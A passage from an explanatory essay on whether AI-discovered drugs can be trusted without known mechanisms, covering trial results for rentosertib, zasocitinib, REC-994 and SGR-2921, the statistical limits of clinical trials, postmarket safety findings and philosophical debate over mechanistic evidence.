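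Dropouts also make the lung results harder to interpret. If they were getting worse, the average among those who stayed would look too good. Insilico filled in the missing values with a statistical method that assumes the recorded data explain any difference between those who left and those who stayed. Insilico Medicine (2025) reported that most side effects were mild or moderate and that all went away after treatment stopped. In the same announcement, the lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, said the groups were fairly small and larger studies were needed to confirm the findings.

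Insilico also looked for signs that the drug was working as intended. In patients on the highest dose, blood levels fell for a protein involved in making collagen, the main material of scars, and rose for an anti-inflammatory protein. Patients with bigger changes in these proteins tended to have bigger gains in lung capacity. These results fit the theory that rentosertib reduces scarring. They are weaker evidence than the comparison with placebo, because the analysis was exploratory and researchers who measure many proteins will find some that match the outcome by chance.

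A larger trial should settle much of this. Insilico Medicine (2026) plans a Phase 3 trial in which 320 patients will take rentosertib once a day or a placebo for 52 weeks. It announced on 9 September that it had dosed the first patient. If the patients split evenly and vary as much as those in Phase 2a, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would shrink from about 130 mL to about 45 mL. It will probably be somewhat wider, since people's lungs change more in a year than in 12 weeks. If the true benefit is near 119 mL, a trial of this size would very likely detect it.

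### Zasocitinib and the meaning of "AI-discovered"

Zasocitinib, a daily tablet from the Japanese company Takeda, has already passed the kind of trial that rentosertib is just starting. It is meant to treat psoriasis, in which an overactive immune system causes scaly, itchy patches of skin. The drug blocks TYK2, an enzyme that relays signals in the immune system.

Takeda ran two Phase 3 trials that compared zasocitinib with a placebo and with apremilast, an older tablet. In one of them, which enrolled 1,108 people, more than half of those on zasocitinib improved by at least 90% on a standard psoriasis severity score within 16 weeks, and about 30% had completely clear skin, RTTNews reports. According to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Takeda’s Phase 3 Zasocitinib Studies Show High Skin Clearance Rates*, 77% and 74% of patients with scalp psoriasis, which is hard to treat, had a clear or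 almost clear scalp after 16 weeks of zasocitinib in the two trials, compared with 42% and 30% on apremilast and 7% and 13% on placebo. The most common side effects through week 24 were respiratory infections, colds and acne, according to AJMC (2025).

Takeda then tested zasocitinib against Sotyktu, a Bristol Myers Squibb drug that also blocks TYK2. In June 2026, the company announced that zasocitinib had done better on every main and secondary measure, but it did not give detailed data (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) later reported that 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at week 16, compared with 14% on Sotyktu. At those rates, for about every five patients treated with zasocitinib instead of Sotyktu, one more would end up with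 completely clear skin. The FDA has given zasocitinib a priority review and is due to decide in mid-March 2027.

These results are much stronger than rentosertib's, but did AI discover zasocitinib? Nimbus Therapeutics, a small American company, developed the drug with the chemistry software company Schrödinger before Takeda bought it. Schrödinger is best known for simulating physics. Its software represents the atoms of a protein and a candidate drug, calculates the forces between them, and estimates whether a small change to the drug would make it bind more tightly. Chemists can then make only the versions with the best estimates.

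The case for counting zasocitinib as AI-discovered is that software saved chemists from making and testing many more molecules. Machine learning can also help, because a model trained on simulation results for a few thousand molecules can estimate the results for millions of others. The case against is that the main calculation uses equations that people wrote and can inspect, whereas "AI" now usually means a system that has learnt from data. The software also didn't find the drug's target, TYK2. Doctors were already treating psoriasis by blocking TYK2 with Sotyktu, which went on sale in 2022.

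Zasocitinib has the best trial results of any AI-linked drug, and it probably should count for an investor who wants to know whether computers can help design better drugs. It is much less relevant to whether we should trust black boxes, because it is also one of the least mysterious of these drugs. Physicists know what each step of a physics simulation means and why it is there, even if the simulation is too long for anyone to follow by hand.

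### A drug without a chosen target

Recursion Pharmaceuticals took a different approach to cerebral cavernous malformation, a rare disease in which clusters of abnormal blood vessels in the brain can cause seizures, disability and strokes. Mutations in any of three genes can cause the inherited form. Researchers switched off one of these genes in human blood-vessel cells, which changed how the cells looked under a microscope. They then used a form of phenotypic screening, adding known compounds to the cells and using software to find any that made them look healthy again.

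The search led to REC-994. Fierce Biotech's *Recursion's phase 2 brain disease trial yields scant evidence of efficacy* describes the drug as a superoxide scavenger, meaning that it removes a reactive form of oxygen that can damage cells. Recursion therefore knew something about the drug's chemistry, but it had not started from a target, and removing superoxide might help a malformed blood vessel in many different ways.

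Recursion randomised 62 patients to take 200 mg of REC-994, 400 mg or a placebo for 12 months. The main aim was again to test safety, and side effects were about as common on the drug as on the placebo. BioSpace's *Recursion Reports Thin Mid-Stage Efficacy Data for Rare Brain Disease Therapy* noted that neither patients nor doctors reported any improvement. MedPath's *Recursion's REC-994 Shows Promising Safety and Efficacy Signals* was more positive about the same trial, because brain scans showed that lesions had shrunk in half of the patients on the higher dose. But if lesions mostly stay the same size and scans are slightly inaccurate, about half of them will appear to shrink in any group, so this result means little without the placebo group's figure. With roughly 20 patients in each group, even a sizeable difference could be due to chance.

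After the first year, patients could stay in the trial and take the drug. In May 2025, Recursion ended the programme because the promising trends had not lasted. According to its statement, published in the Alliance to Cure Cavernous Malformation's *Recursion’s REC-994* (2025), the trends faded in patients who stayed on 400 mg, in those who moved up from 200 mg and, most importantly, in those who switched from the placebo. If the drug worked, this last group should have started to improve once they took it.

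A year later, the Alliance to Cure Cavernous Malformation, a patient group, announced in *REC-994 Assets Transferred* that it had licensed the drug from Recursion and would continue developing it. The group called the news "cautiously optimistic". No drug company had developed a treatment specifically for this disease before, so the group's members have good reason to want another look at the data.

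By itself, this failure counts very little against looking for drugs without a target. According to the FDA's guide, about two-thirds of all drugs that enter Phase 2 go no further, and most of those have targets. The failure also fits the argument for trusting trials, since doctors didn't need to know how REC-994 was supposed to work to see that it wasn't helping. But it is a warning about rentosertib, whose encouraging signs came from a 12-week trial. REC-994's came from a trial of similar size that lasted a year, and they disappeared when patients took the drug for longer.

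### Two deaths in a leukaemia trial

Schrödinger also develops its own drugs. One, SGR-2921, blocks CDC7, an enzyme that helps cells start copying their DNA. Cancer cells divide often, so interfering with this copying might kill them. In laboratory experiments on leukaemia from patients, SGR-2921 had worked both alone and with other drugs. According to Fierce Biotech's *Schrödinger abandons CDC7 inhibitor after therapy is linked to 2 patient deaths*, executives had spoken of the drug's "best-in-class potential".

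The Phase 1 trial began in September 2023 in patients whose acute myeloid leukaemia had come back or resisted treatment, and some with a related blood disorder. *Study of SGR-2921 in Relapsed/Refractory Acute Myeloid Leukemia or Myelodysplastic Syndrome*, the trial's public registry entry, lists a planned total of about 50 patients. Successive groups would receive different doses, there would be no placebo group, and everyone would know what they were taking.

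In August 2025, Schrödinger stopped developing its leukaemia drug SGR-2921. The drug had shown early signs of acting against the disease, but the company said it "was considered to have contributed to two deaths" (*Schrödinger Ends Leukemia Treatment Development Program*, American Pharmaceutical Review). Beaney (2025) reports that both patients were taking SGR-2921 on its own. Schrödinger had always intended to combine it with other drugs, and concluded that this would now be difficult.

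The trial had no comparison group to show how many patients would have died without the drug, and people with this kind of leukaemia often die within months. Doctors had to judge from each patient's illness whether the drug had contributed to the death. So the claim that randomised trials measure harm directly doesn't apply to the first stage of testing for many cancer drugs. At that stage, some understanding of what a drug does in the body can help doctors decide whether it caused a death.

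The deaths occurred even though SGR-2921 had a named target, a sensible theory of how it would work and supportive laboratory results. The drug came from the same company's software as zasocitinib, so anyone who credits AI with the psoriasis drug's success should also count the leukaemia drug as an AI failure.

### Do AI-discovered drugs succeed more often?

Four drugs are too few to show whether AI improves the odds. In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group, whose clients include drug companies, published the first industry-wide analysis of AI-discovered drugs. They found that 80 to 90% succeeded in Phase 1, compared with a historical average of 40 to 65%, according to Health Tech World's *AI-discovered drugs achieved higher success rate than those by humans* (2024). About 40% succeeded in Phase 2, which Buntz describes as roughly the same rate as for conventional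 drugs.

These percentages come from a small number of drugs. By December 2023, 24 had completed Phase 1, and 21 of those had succeeded. Ten had completed Phase 2, and four of those had succeeded. The 95% confidence intervals are about 69% to 96% for Phase 1 and 17% to 69% for Phase 2. The historical average is uncertain too. By the FDA guide's estimate, about 70% of all drugs move on from Phase 1, which is within the interval for AI-discovered drugs.

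The analysis also grouped together new molecules, vaccines, antibodies, and existing drugs for which AI had suggested a new use. People have usually taken an existing drug before, so its makers have a good idea of what dose is safe. Such a drug should pass Phase 1 more easily than a new one, whether or not AI suggested it.

Success rates also depend on what counts as success. REC-994 met the main goal of its Phase 2 trial, which was safety, but Recursion then abandoned it. It would count as a success if success means meeting a trial's main goal, but not if it means going on to the next phase. Companies also drop drugs that have done well when they run out of money or change their plans. A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers classified such cases.

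Even if the advantage in Phase 1 is real, it may not continue in Phase 2. Success in Phase 1 depends mostly on properties of the molecule, such as how well the body absorbs it. Insilico's chemists used software to work on such properties when they fixed the early versions of rentosertib. Success in Phase 2 depends much more on whether the theory of the disease was right.

Even an advantage limited to Phase 1 would be useful. At the analysis's success rates for the first two phases and the FDA's estimate for Phase 3, nine or ten of every hundred AI-discovered drugs would get through all three, instead of six or seven. But the count ended before Recursion dropped REC-994 and before Insilico had results from its Phase 2a trial. With only ten drugs in the Phase 2 sample, one more success or failure would move the rate by several percentage points. Buntz mentions other failures by then, including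 a cancer drug from Exscientia and a skin drug from BenevolentAI, two of the best-known AI drug companies of the time.

### How mysterious are these drugs?

People who worry about unexplained treatments might expect AI-discovered drugs to be full of examples. The four drugs provide, at most, one:

| Drug | What the software did | What the drug acts on | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib | Ranked the target first and designed the molecule | TNIK | Phase 3 began in September 2026 |
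| Zasocitinib | Helped to design the molecule | TYK2 | Passed Phase 3; FDA decision due in March 2027 |
| SGR-2921 | Helped to design the molecule | CDC7 | Stopped in Phase 1 after two deaths |
| REC-994 | Picked out a compound by its effect on cells | No chosen target; removes superoxide | Stopped after Phase 2 |

Rentosertib is the most interesting of these because AI was involved in both choosing the target and designing the molecule. After PandaOmics ranked TNIK first, Ren and colleagues ran what they call a transparency analysis to find out what its scores were based on. The analysis linked TNIK to processes that biologists already associate with scarring, such as the formation of the cells that make scar tissue. This explanation is post hoc and has the usual weaknesses of such explanations, but the case for TNIK doesn't depend on it. The team also silenced the TNIK gene in lung cells,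 without using the drug, and saw changes like those the drug produced. This evidence is equally strong regardless of how PandaOmics chose TNIK.

Even so, identifying a drug's target doesn't fully explain how the drug works. When the team tested rentosertib on a large panel of kinases, it blocked TNIK most strongly, but at higher concentrations it also blocked others, most of which have some role in scarring. If patients in the Phase 3 trial do better, part of the benefit may be an off-target effect, meaning it comes from the drug acting on something other than its target. The trial could show that rentosertib works without showing how much of the benefit comes from blocking TNIK.

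So far, trials have mostly tested AI-discovered drugs that scientists can at least partly explain. They therefore provide little support for the premise that AI will find many more treatments nobody can explain. For most diseases, companies still prefer to start with a target, for practical reasons. A program that designs a molecule to fit a protein has to be given the protein, and a drug with a known mechanism may be approved after one large trial instead of two. Opaque models have, however, picked out antibiotics before anyone knew how they killed bacteria.

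REC-994 came closest to testing whether doctors should adopt a treatment that AI found and nobody could explain, but it failed, so regulators never had to decide whether to approve it. If it had worked, doctors would have known what the drug does in a test tube but not exactly why it helps the brain. They have prescribed paracetamol for decades with roughly that level of understanding.

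## What can clinical trials miss?

In rentosertib's Phase 2a trial, 54 patients took the drug for up to 12 weeks and 17 took a placebo. If the drug caused a fatal reaction in one of every 50 patients, there was about a one-in-three chance that none of the 54 would have one (0.98⁵⁴ ≈ 0.34). Larger trials miss less, but what they can still miss matters because the argument for trusting unexplained treatments assumes that trials measure benefit and harm directly.

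### Rare harms

Suppose nobody in a trial of *n* people suffers some serious harm, such as liver failure. The drug may never cause it, or may cause it rarely enough that everyone escaped by chance. A short calculation gives the highest risk that is still plausible. If the drug harms a fraction *p* of the people who take it, the chance that all *n* people escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out a risk if it would have made this result less than 5% likely, so the highest plausible risk is the one for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

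This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who claimed no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. They say it applies to groups of more than 30 patients.

| People who took the drug, none of them harmed | Highest plausible risk | Cases per million users at that risk |
|---|---|---|
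| 71 | 1 in 24 | about 42,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

The FDA's guide gives 3,000 participants as the upper end of the usual range for Phase 3, and few trials come close to 30,000. These figures also overstate how many people take the drug, because they include people on the placebo. Rentosertib's trial enrolled 71 patients, but only 54 took the drug, so the ceiling on the rate of a harm that none of them suffered is 1 in 18. If half of the 320 patients in its Phase 3 trial take the drug and none suffers a particular harm, the ceiling will still be about 1 in 53.

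*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, points out that the rule applies to subgroups too. If 150 of the 3,000 people who took a drug were over 80 and none of them was harmed, the risk for people of that age could still be 2%.

Even when a treatment causes harm during a trial, investigators may not recognise it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who combine studies, advises them to ask how thoroughly investigators looked for harms before accepting a report that there were none. Harm from a drug is hardest to recognise when the same problem is common in patients who don't take it. In the rentosertib trial, 12 of the 17 placebo patients had at least one adverse event, compared with 15 of the 18 on the highest dose, according to *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary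 fibrosis*. Nobody can tell from such numbers whether the drug caused any additional harm.

Large trials have the same problem with smaller effects. Imagine a drug that raises the yearly risk of a heart attack by a third, from 1% to 1.33%. With 1,500 people in each group, investigators would expect about 20 heart attacks on the drug and 15 on the placebo over a year, a difference that could easily arise by chance. They would need roughly 16,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Yet if a million people took the drug for a year, it would cause about 3,300 extra heart attacks.

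### Late harms

A trial can't provide direct evidence about harms that begin after it ends, however many patients it recruits. A hundred people taking a drug for ten years and a thousand taking it for one both add up to a thousand years of treatment, but only the ten-year trial could reveal a harm that takes five years to develop.

Regulators know this and accept quite small numbers. In its guideline, the ICH, a body through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, expects about 1,500 people to have taken a drug meant for long-term use, but asks for only 100 of them to have taken it for at least a year. According to the guideline, if none of the 100 has a serious reaction, there is reasonable assurance, by the rule of three, that the risk over one year is no more than 3%. The ICH asks for a full year because of a concern that some serious harms may occur only after more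 than six months of treatment, according to the copy published by the PMDA, Japan's drug regulator. Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals follow patients for six months or less, as researchers at Yale noted in MDedge's *Postmarket safety events common in FDA-approved drugs*.

The published side-effect data for zasocitinib cover 24 weeks, but people can have psoriasis for decades. Companies often let patients continue a drug after the trial, which provides longer records but may end the comparison with a placebo. In the REC-994 trial, for example, patients on the placebo could switch to the drug after a year. After that, there was no untreated group for estimating how often late harms would have happened without the drug.

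### Drugs that pass by luck

A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial, and a drug that works can also fail. Investigators often plan for 80% power, which means that a drug with the benefit they hope for has a 20% chance of failing.

At that power, if 100 of 1,000 candidates work, about 80 good drugs pass along with 22 or 23 useless ones. If only 10 work, 8 good drugs pass along with about 25 useless ones. A second trial changes the odds dramatically:

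| Candidates that work | Real drugs among those that pass one trial | Real drugs among those that pass two |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | 78% | 99% |
| 10 of 1,000 | 24% | 91% |

The second trial removes nearly all the useless drugs, because fewer than one in a thousand would pass both by luck. But it also removes a fifth of the good drugs that passed the first. Regulators could instead set a stricter threshold for a single trial, allowing a useless drug only a 0.25% chance of passing. Companies could keep 80% power by making the trial about 70% larger. With 10 good drugs among the 1,000, about three-quarters of those that passed would then be good.

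By the same arithmetic, AI could make passing a trial either weaker or stronger evidence that a drug works. Suppose a program increases the number of candidates from 1,000 to 10,000 but adds none that work. The 100 good drugs still produce 80 passes, but nearly 250 useless drugs also pass, and the share of passing drugs that work falls from 78% to 24%. Suppose instead that the program still produces 1,000 candidates, but 300 of them work. Then 240 good drugs pass along with 17 or 18 useless ones, and the share rises to 93%. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (August 2026) predicts that AI will multiply the number of candidates. It is still uncertain whether AI will also increase the share that work, since only ten AI-discovered drugs had completed Phase 2 when Jayatunga and colleagues counted them.

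Earlier stages weed out many bad candidates, so the drugs that reach Phase 3 are not a random set of molecules. According to the FDA's guide, 25 to 30% of drugs in Phase 3 move on. Working backwards from that rate suggests that about a third of the drugs entering Phase 3 work, and that about 94% of those that pass do. These estimates are rough because companies also drop drugs over money or side effects. But they mean that the worst figures above describe a possible future, in which companies respond to cheap candidates by testing them less carefully before Phase 3.

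Knowing a drug's mechanism gives scientists more reason to expect, before the trial begins, that the drug will work. This is why the FDA's draft guidance of June 2026 may require stricter evidence from a single trial when scientists don't understand the disease and the drug well. Defenders of unexplained treatments can accept this, because a company can supply more trial evidence without finding out how the drug works.

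The FDA now asks for less of that evidence by default, though, requiring a single pivotal trial for most drugs. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that former senior officials had concerns about how the agency developed and announced the change. The policy is partly in line with what the agency was already doing, since *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that the most common number of studies behind an approval has been one since 2017.

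A second trial also helps with problems other than luck. If a trial is badly designed, an exact copy may repeat the mistake, so the FDA suggests in its draft that two different trials can be more persuasive. Its example is a diabetes drug tested first in people who treat their diabetes only with diet and exercise, and then in people already taking two or three other drugs. The second trial also adds patients. If 1,500 people take the drug in each trial and none suffers a particular harm, the highest plausible risk of that harm falls from 1 in 500 after the first trial to 1 in 1,000 after both. The FDA also acknowledges in the draft that a trial may be big enough to show that a drug works but too small or too short to show that it is safe, so the company may need to run another.

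### Combinations of drugs

Many patients take several medicines at once, and a drug that is safe alone may be dangerous with another. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, thinks this problem is part of what Zittrain calls intellectual debt, and that it gets worse when nobody knows how the drugs work. As more unexplained drugs reach the market, the number of tests needed to find harmful interactions must "scale exponentially". In practice, Zittrain adds, doctors discover the interactions after the drugs go on sale and patients come to harm.

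There are far too many pairs of drugs to test each pair in a separate trial. With 100 drugs, there are 4,950 pairs (100 × 99 ÷ 2, dividing by two so that no pair is counted twice), and with 1,000 drugs, there are 499,500. Ten times as many drugs make about a hundred times as many pairs, which is fast growth but not exponential. The number of combinations of any size does grow exponentially, because each new drug can be either included or left out, which doubles the total. That total is about 10³⁰ for 100 drugs and 10³⁰¹ for 1,000, though most of these combinations are of no practical interest, since nobody takes 50 medicines together.

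Ordinary trials don't test drug interactions well. Suppose 1,500 people take a new drug in a trial and 4% of them, or 60 people, also take a particular blood pressure tablet. If none of the 60 has a bad reaction to the combination, the risk could still be 1 in 20. Investigators may also exclude people who take certain medicines because they fear an interaction. If a harm does appear, they may not be able to tell which drug caused it, as with the liver problems in patients who took both rentosertib and nintedanib.

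Zittrain is right that knowledge can replace many tests, but the claim holds only for some interactions, not for unexplained drugs in general. Many interactions happen because one drug blocks a liver enzyme that breaks down another, so the second builds up in the blood. Laboratories could test 1,000 drugs against ten such enzymes in 10,000 experiments and predict many of the dangerous pairs without testing all half a million. This works for unexplained drugs too, because nobody has to know what a migraine tablet does in the brain to learn which enzyme breaks it down. The missing explanation matters more when two drugs interact through their effects, for example because both slow the heart by different routes.

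### Steadier hearts and more deaths

Trials often use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as cholesterol level that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Researchers can measure a drug's effect on cholesterol within weeks, but finding out whether it prevents heart attacks may take years. However, a drug may improve the measurement without helping the patient.

In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that people who had extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs could suppress these beats, and it seemed reasonable that this would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested that assumption. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, from June 1987 doctors first gave patients the drugs openly to see who responded, then randomised only the responders to a drug or a placebo under double-blind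 conditions. If the trial had measured success by the suppression of irregular beats, the drugs would have met that standard before randomisation.

Investigators stopped giving patients two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in April 1989 because too many people were dying. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) gives the deaths after an average of ten months:

| Cause of death | On encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | On placebo (743 patients) |
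|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

About one extra patient died for every 21 who took encainide or flecainide. Fainting, new heart attacks, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about equally common in the two groups, so tracking them would not have revealed the danger. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when the investigators stopped that part early too because of excess deaths. The 1991 paper said that nobody knew how encainide and flecainide had caused the extra deaths.

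CAST supports both sides of the argument about unexplained treatments. The theory was easy to understand but wrong, and a randomised trial showed this by counting deaths, as London would expect. But CAST also shows that passing a trial can mean very little unless we know what the trial measured. A rule that allows treatments without an explanation is safest when the trial measures survival, or how well people feel and function.

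A trial that uses a surrogate still needs some explanation. In its draft guidance, the FDA prefers direct outcomes where feasible, and asks companies that use a surrogate for scientific evidence connecting the drug's effect on the measurement to its effect on patients. That evidence is harder to provide when nobody knows how the drug works. Suppose older blood pressure tablets prevent strokes, and an AI-discovered compound lowers blood pressure by the same amount in some unknown way. It may well prevent strokes too, but it may also have another effect that the older tablets don't, and the blood pressure reading won't reveal it.

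### Patients outside the trial

Even a large trial that counts deaths shows only how a drug affects the kinds of people who took part. Investigators often leave out people who are very old, pregnant or seriously ill with something else, because these patients are at greater risk and make the results harder to interpret. Doctors then have to decide whether to give these patients the drug.

Randomisation makes the two groups in a trial similar to each other, but not to everyone who will later take the drug. In an invented example, a blood thinner prevents ten strokes and causes four serious bleeds among 1,000 trial patients in their sixties. Among 1,000 people over 85, whose kidneys remove the drug more slowly, it prevents 12 strokes but causes 20 serious bleeds. The trial was fair and its result was correct, but a doctor who applied it to a woman of 88 might harm her.

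One way to deal with this is to test the drug in the missing patients. The FDA's draft says a second trial may be appropriate when the intended users are older or younger than the people in the first. The other way is to argue that the missing patients resemble the tested ones in the ways that matter. The FDA sometimes allows this for children. A company can rely on a drug's proven benefit in adults if it has evidence that the disease develops similarly in children and that their bodies handle the drug and respond to it similarly. It may still have to collect more safety data.

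The second way depends on knowing which differences matter. We don't worry that a blood thinner trial had too few people with red hair, because we have no reason to think hair colour affects how the drug works. Kidney function might affect it. When a drug's mechanism is unknown, researchers can still measure how fast the kidneys remove it, but they have less idea what else to check. Defenders of "it works, so trust it" can ask for broader trials, which help, and the FDA's draft also discourages exclusions without a scientific reason. But a trial that includes every kind of person will have only a few of each, and its main result will be an average over all of them.

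Doctors also had to generalise from the patients in CAST to others. The trial studied people who had recently had a heart attack, but according to Healio's *CAST Trial*, it led to advice against using drugs of this type in anyone with coronary artery disease. That advice relied on a judgement that the drugs would also endanger people with similar hearts. Doctors who insisted on another trial first would have had to wait for more patients to die.

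### What turns up after approval

Clinical trials can miss serious safety problems. Downing and colleagues followed 222 new treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, 71 of them (32%) had a new safety problem serious enough for the agency to act. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, lists 123 agency actions: three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American drug label) and 59 safety announcements. The median time from approval to a problem was 4.2 years, according to KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals Followed By Major Safety Actions*.

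Only three of the 222 drugs left the market for safety reasons. The painkiller Bextra and the bowel drug Zelnorm were withdrawn because of heart risks, and the psoriasis drug Raptiva because it increased the risk of a rare, fatal brain infection. For the other drugs with safety problems, doctors mostly learnt who should avoid the drug or what to watch for.

A newer and larger study, *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026), found a lower rate. The FDA had taken safety action on 130 of 560 treatments approved from 2001 to 2019 (23%). The agency withdrew only 1.4%, AJMC reports. Some of the later drugs had been on sale for only about five years when the study ended, so more of them may still face safety action. An older study, cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, estimated a 20% chance that a drug would get a new boxed warning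 or be withdrawn within 25 years. Half of the new warnings came more than seven years after launch.

Drugs approved on surrogate endpoints may need closer watching. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) examined 52 cancer drugs that reached the market early on this basis. The FDA took safety action on 36 of them, a median of 2.2 years later, mostly by adding warnings to the label. It withdrew two for safety reasons. The study had no comparison group of cancer drugs approved in the normal way, and it counted milder warnings than Downing's study did, so comparing the two studies' percentages doesn't show how much riskier early approval is.

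Defenders of trials can fairly reply that all these problems came to light, so the system works. After approval, millions of people may take a drug for years, which tests it on a much larger scale than trials do, and regulators can add a warning or withdraw it. Caleb Alexander, a drug-safety researcher at Johns Hopkins, told KFF Health News that the findings show the importance of monitoring drugs after approval. This monitoring may be improving. A 2007 law gave the FDA more power to require safety studies of approved drugs. Doernberg and colleagues found that, among drugs with a safety action within five years, the median time to the first one fell from 3.1 years before the law took effect to 1.8 years afterwards. Across all the drugs they studied, though, they found no statistically significant change in how soon the FDA acted.

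Patients who take a drug during those years still bear the risk, and some harms are much easier to spot than others. The FDA relies heavily on voluntary reports from doctors and patients, which critics quoted by KFF Health News call incomplete and late. A very unusual illness, such as Raptiva's brain infection, can stand out even in poor records, but a rise in deaths among people who were already likely to die may not. At the rates in CAST, a doctor with 20 such patients would have seen one or two die within ten months on the drugs and perhaps one without them, and every death would have looked like the result of the heart attack.

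## Does knowing how a drug works make it safer?

Many of the harms that trials miss become known only after large numbers of people have taken the drug. Someone who understood how the drug worked might have predicted them. Philosophers of medicine disagree about how far to rely on such knowledge, and there is evidence for both sides in the history of drug disasters.

### The Russo-Williamson thesis

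In 1992, a group led by David Sackett and Gordon Guyatt at McMaster University in Canada published a programme for what they called evidence-based medicine, in which doctors would rely more on clinical research and less on intuition or on reasoning about what happens inside the body. Their successors rank types of evidence, with randomised trials near the top. *Establishing causal claims in medicine* (Williamson, 2019) describes two of these rankings. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine ranks reasoning from mechanisms lowest, and a training course in New York ranks animal and test-tube research below opinions.

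The philosophers Jon Williamson and Federica Russo had challenged this approach in 2007. They argued that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires showing that the supposed cause and effect are correlated, even after allowing for other factors that might produce the correlation. It also requires showing that some mechanism links them and accounts for the correlation. Correlations can arise in many ways, and evidence about mechanisms helps to tell these apart. For example, two large studies found more of certain cancers among the heaviest users of mobile phones. The evidence for a mechanism was weak, so the International Agency for Research on Cancer considered chance or bias the more likely explanation.

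The thesis requires good grounds for believing that some mechanism exists, but nobody has to know how it works, so the thesis doesn't rule out unexplained drugs. Williamson accepts that trials can sometimes provide these grounds. If several large, careful trials agree, and chance and bias can't explain the result, something in the body must connect the drug to the benefit. Lithium could qualify on this basis. But Williamson thinks trials alone very rarely meet these conditions, so laboratory evidence usually matters too.

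Jeremy Howick, a philosopher then at Oxford, thinks good trials are enough to justify using a treatment, even if nobody knows how it works. In *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (2011), he points out that doctors accepted general anaesthesia and deep brain stimulation, which suppresses tremors in Parkinson's disease, without knowing how either works. Insisting on a mechanism can also lead to deaths. In the 1840s, Ignaz Semmelweis showed that antiseptic hand-washing reduced deaths from childbed fever, but other doctors rejected the finding, arguably because there was no germ theory to explain it.

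Howick also finds it somewhat circular to use a drug's trial as evidence of its mechanism. If we believe in the mechanism only because the drug worked, requiring evidence of a mechanism adds nothing to the trial result. This seems right for a drug with several good trials behind it, but the requirement matters more when a result is hard to believe. For example, in one trial, somebody prayed in 2000 for half of 3,393 patients who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996. The prayed-for group had significantly shorter hospital stays and fevers.

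Williamson would reject the result because we know of no way a prayer could affect the past. Howick rejects it because of flaws in the trial. The prayers made no clear difference to deaths, the investigators may not have chosen the other outcomes in advance, and the differences were tiny. But most scientists would surely reject the result even if the trial had been flawless. They would be reasoning as the FDA does when it asks for stronger trial evidence for a less plausible drug.

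Howick still thinks reasoning from mechanisms can count as evidence if researchers have identified the whole chain from the treatment to an outcome that patients care about, including how each link behaves under treatment. They must also allow for complexity and chance. Howick's example is radiotherapy for a large goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland that presses on the windpipe. Doctors knew that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe, so they could infer that it would help patients breathe. A later trial found that it did, and Howick questions whether that trial was ethical.

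Few drugs meet these conditions. Howick cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat. Even a treatment supported by both kinds of evidence can turn out to be harmful. Studies of thousands of women found that those who took hormone replacement therapy after the menopause had less heart disease, and oestrogen's effects on blood vessels and cholesterol seemed to explain why. A randomised trial in 2002 then found more heart disease among women on the hormones. Women who did not take hormones had also been more likely to be murdered, which was already a clue that the earlier comparisons were unfair.

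Most of this dispute is about whether treatments work. Safety is a separate question, because a drug can help in the way its makers expect and still kill people through a different mechanism.

### Rofecoxib and the warning before approval

Older painkillers such as ibuprofen block two similar enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Researchers believed that COX-2 caused pain and inflammation while COX-1 helped protect the stomach, so they expected a drug that blocked only COX-2 to relieve pain without causing ulcers. COX-2 has a side pocket that COX-1 lacks, which allows a molecule to fit COX-2 but not COX-1. Merck developed one such molecule, rofecoxib, and sold it as Vioxx.

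Garret FitzGerald's research group noticed a possible danger while drugs of this type were still in development. In volunteers, rofecoxib and a similar drug, celecoxib, reduced production of prostacyclin, which widens blood vessels and stops blood platelets from clumping. Older painkillers reduced prostacyclin too, but unlike the new drugs, they also reduced thromboxane, which makes platelets clump. Grosser, Fries and FitzGerald (2006), in *Biological basis for the cardiovascular consequences of COX-2 inhibition*, explain that because two different molecules reduced prostacyclin, the effect probably came from blocking COX-2 itself. If so, any drug of this kind might cause heart attacks and strokes.

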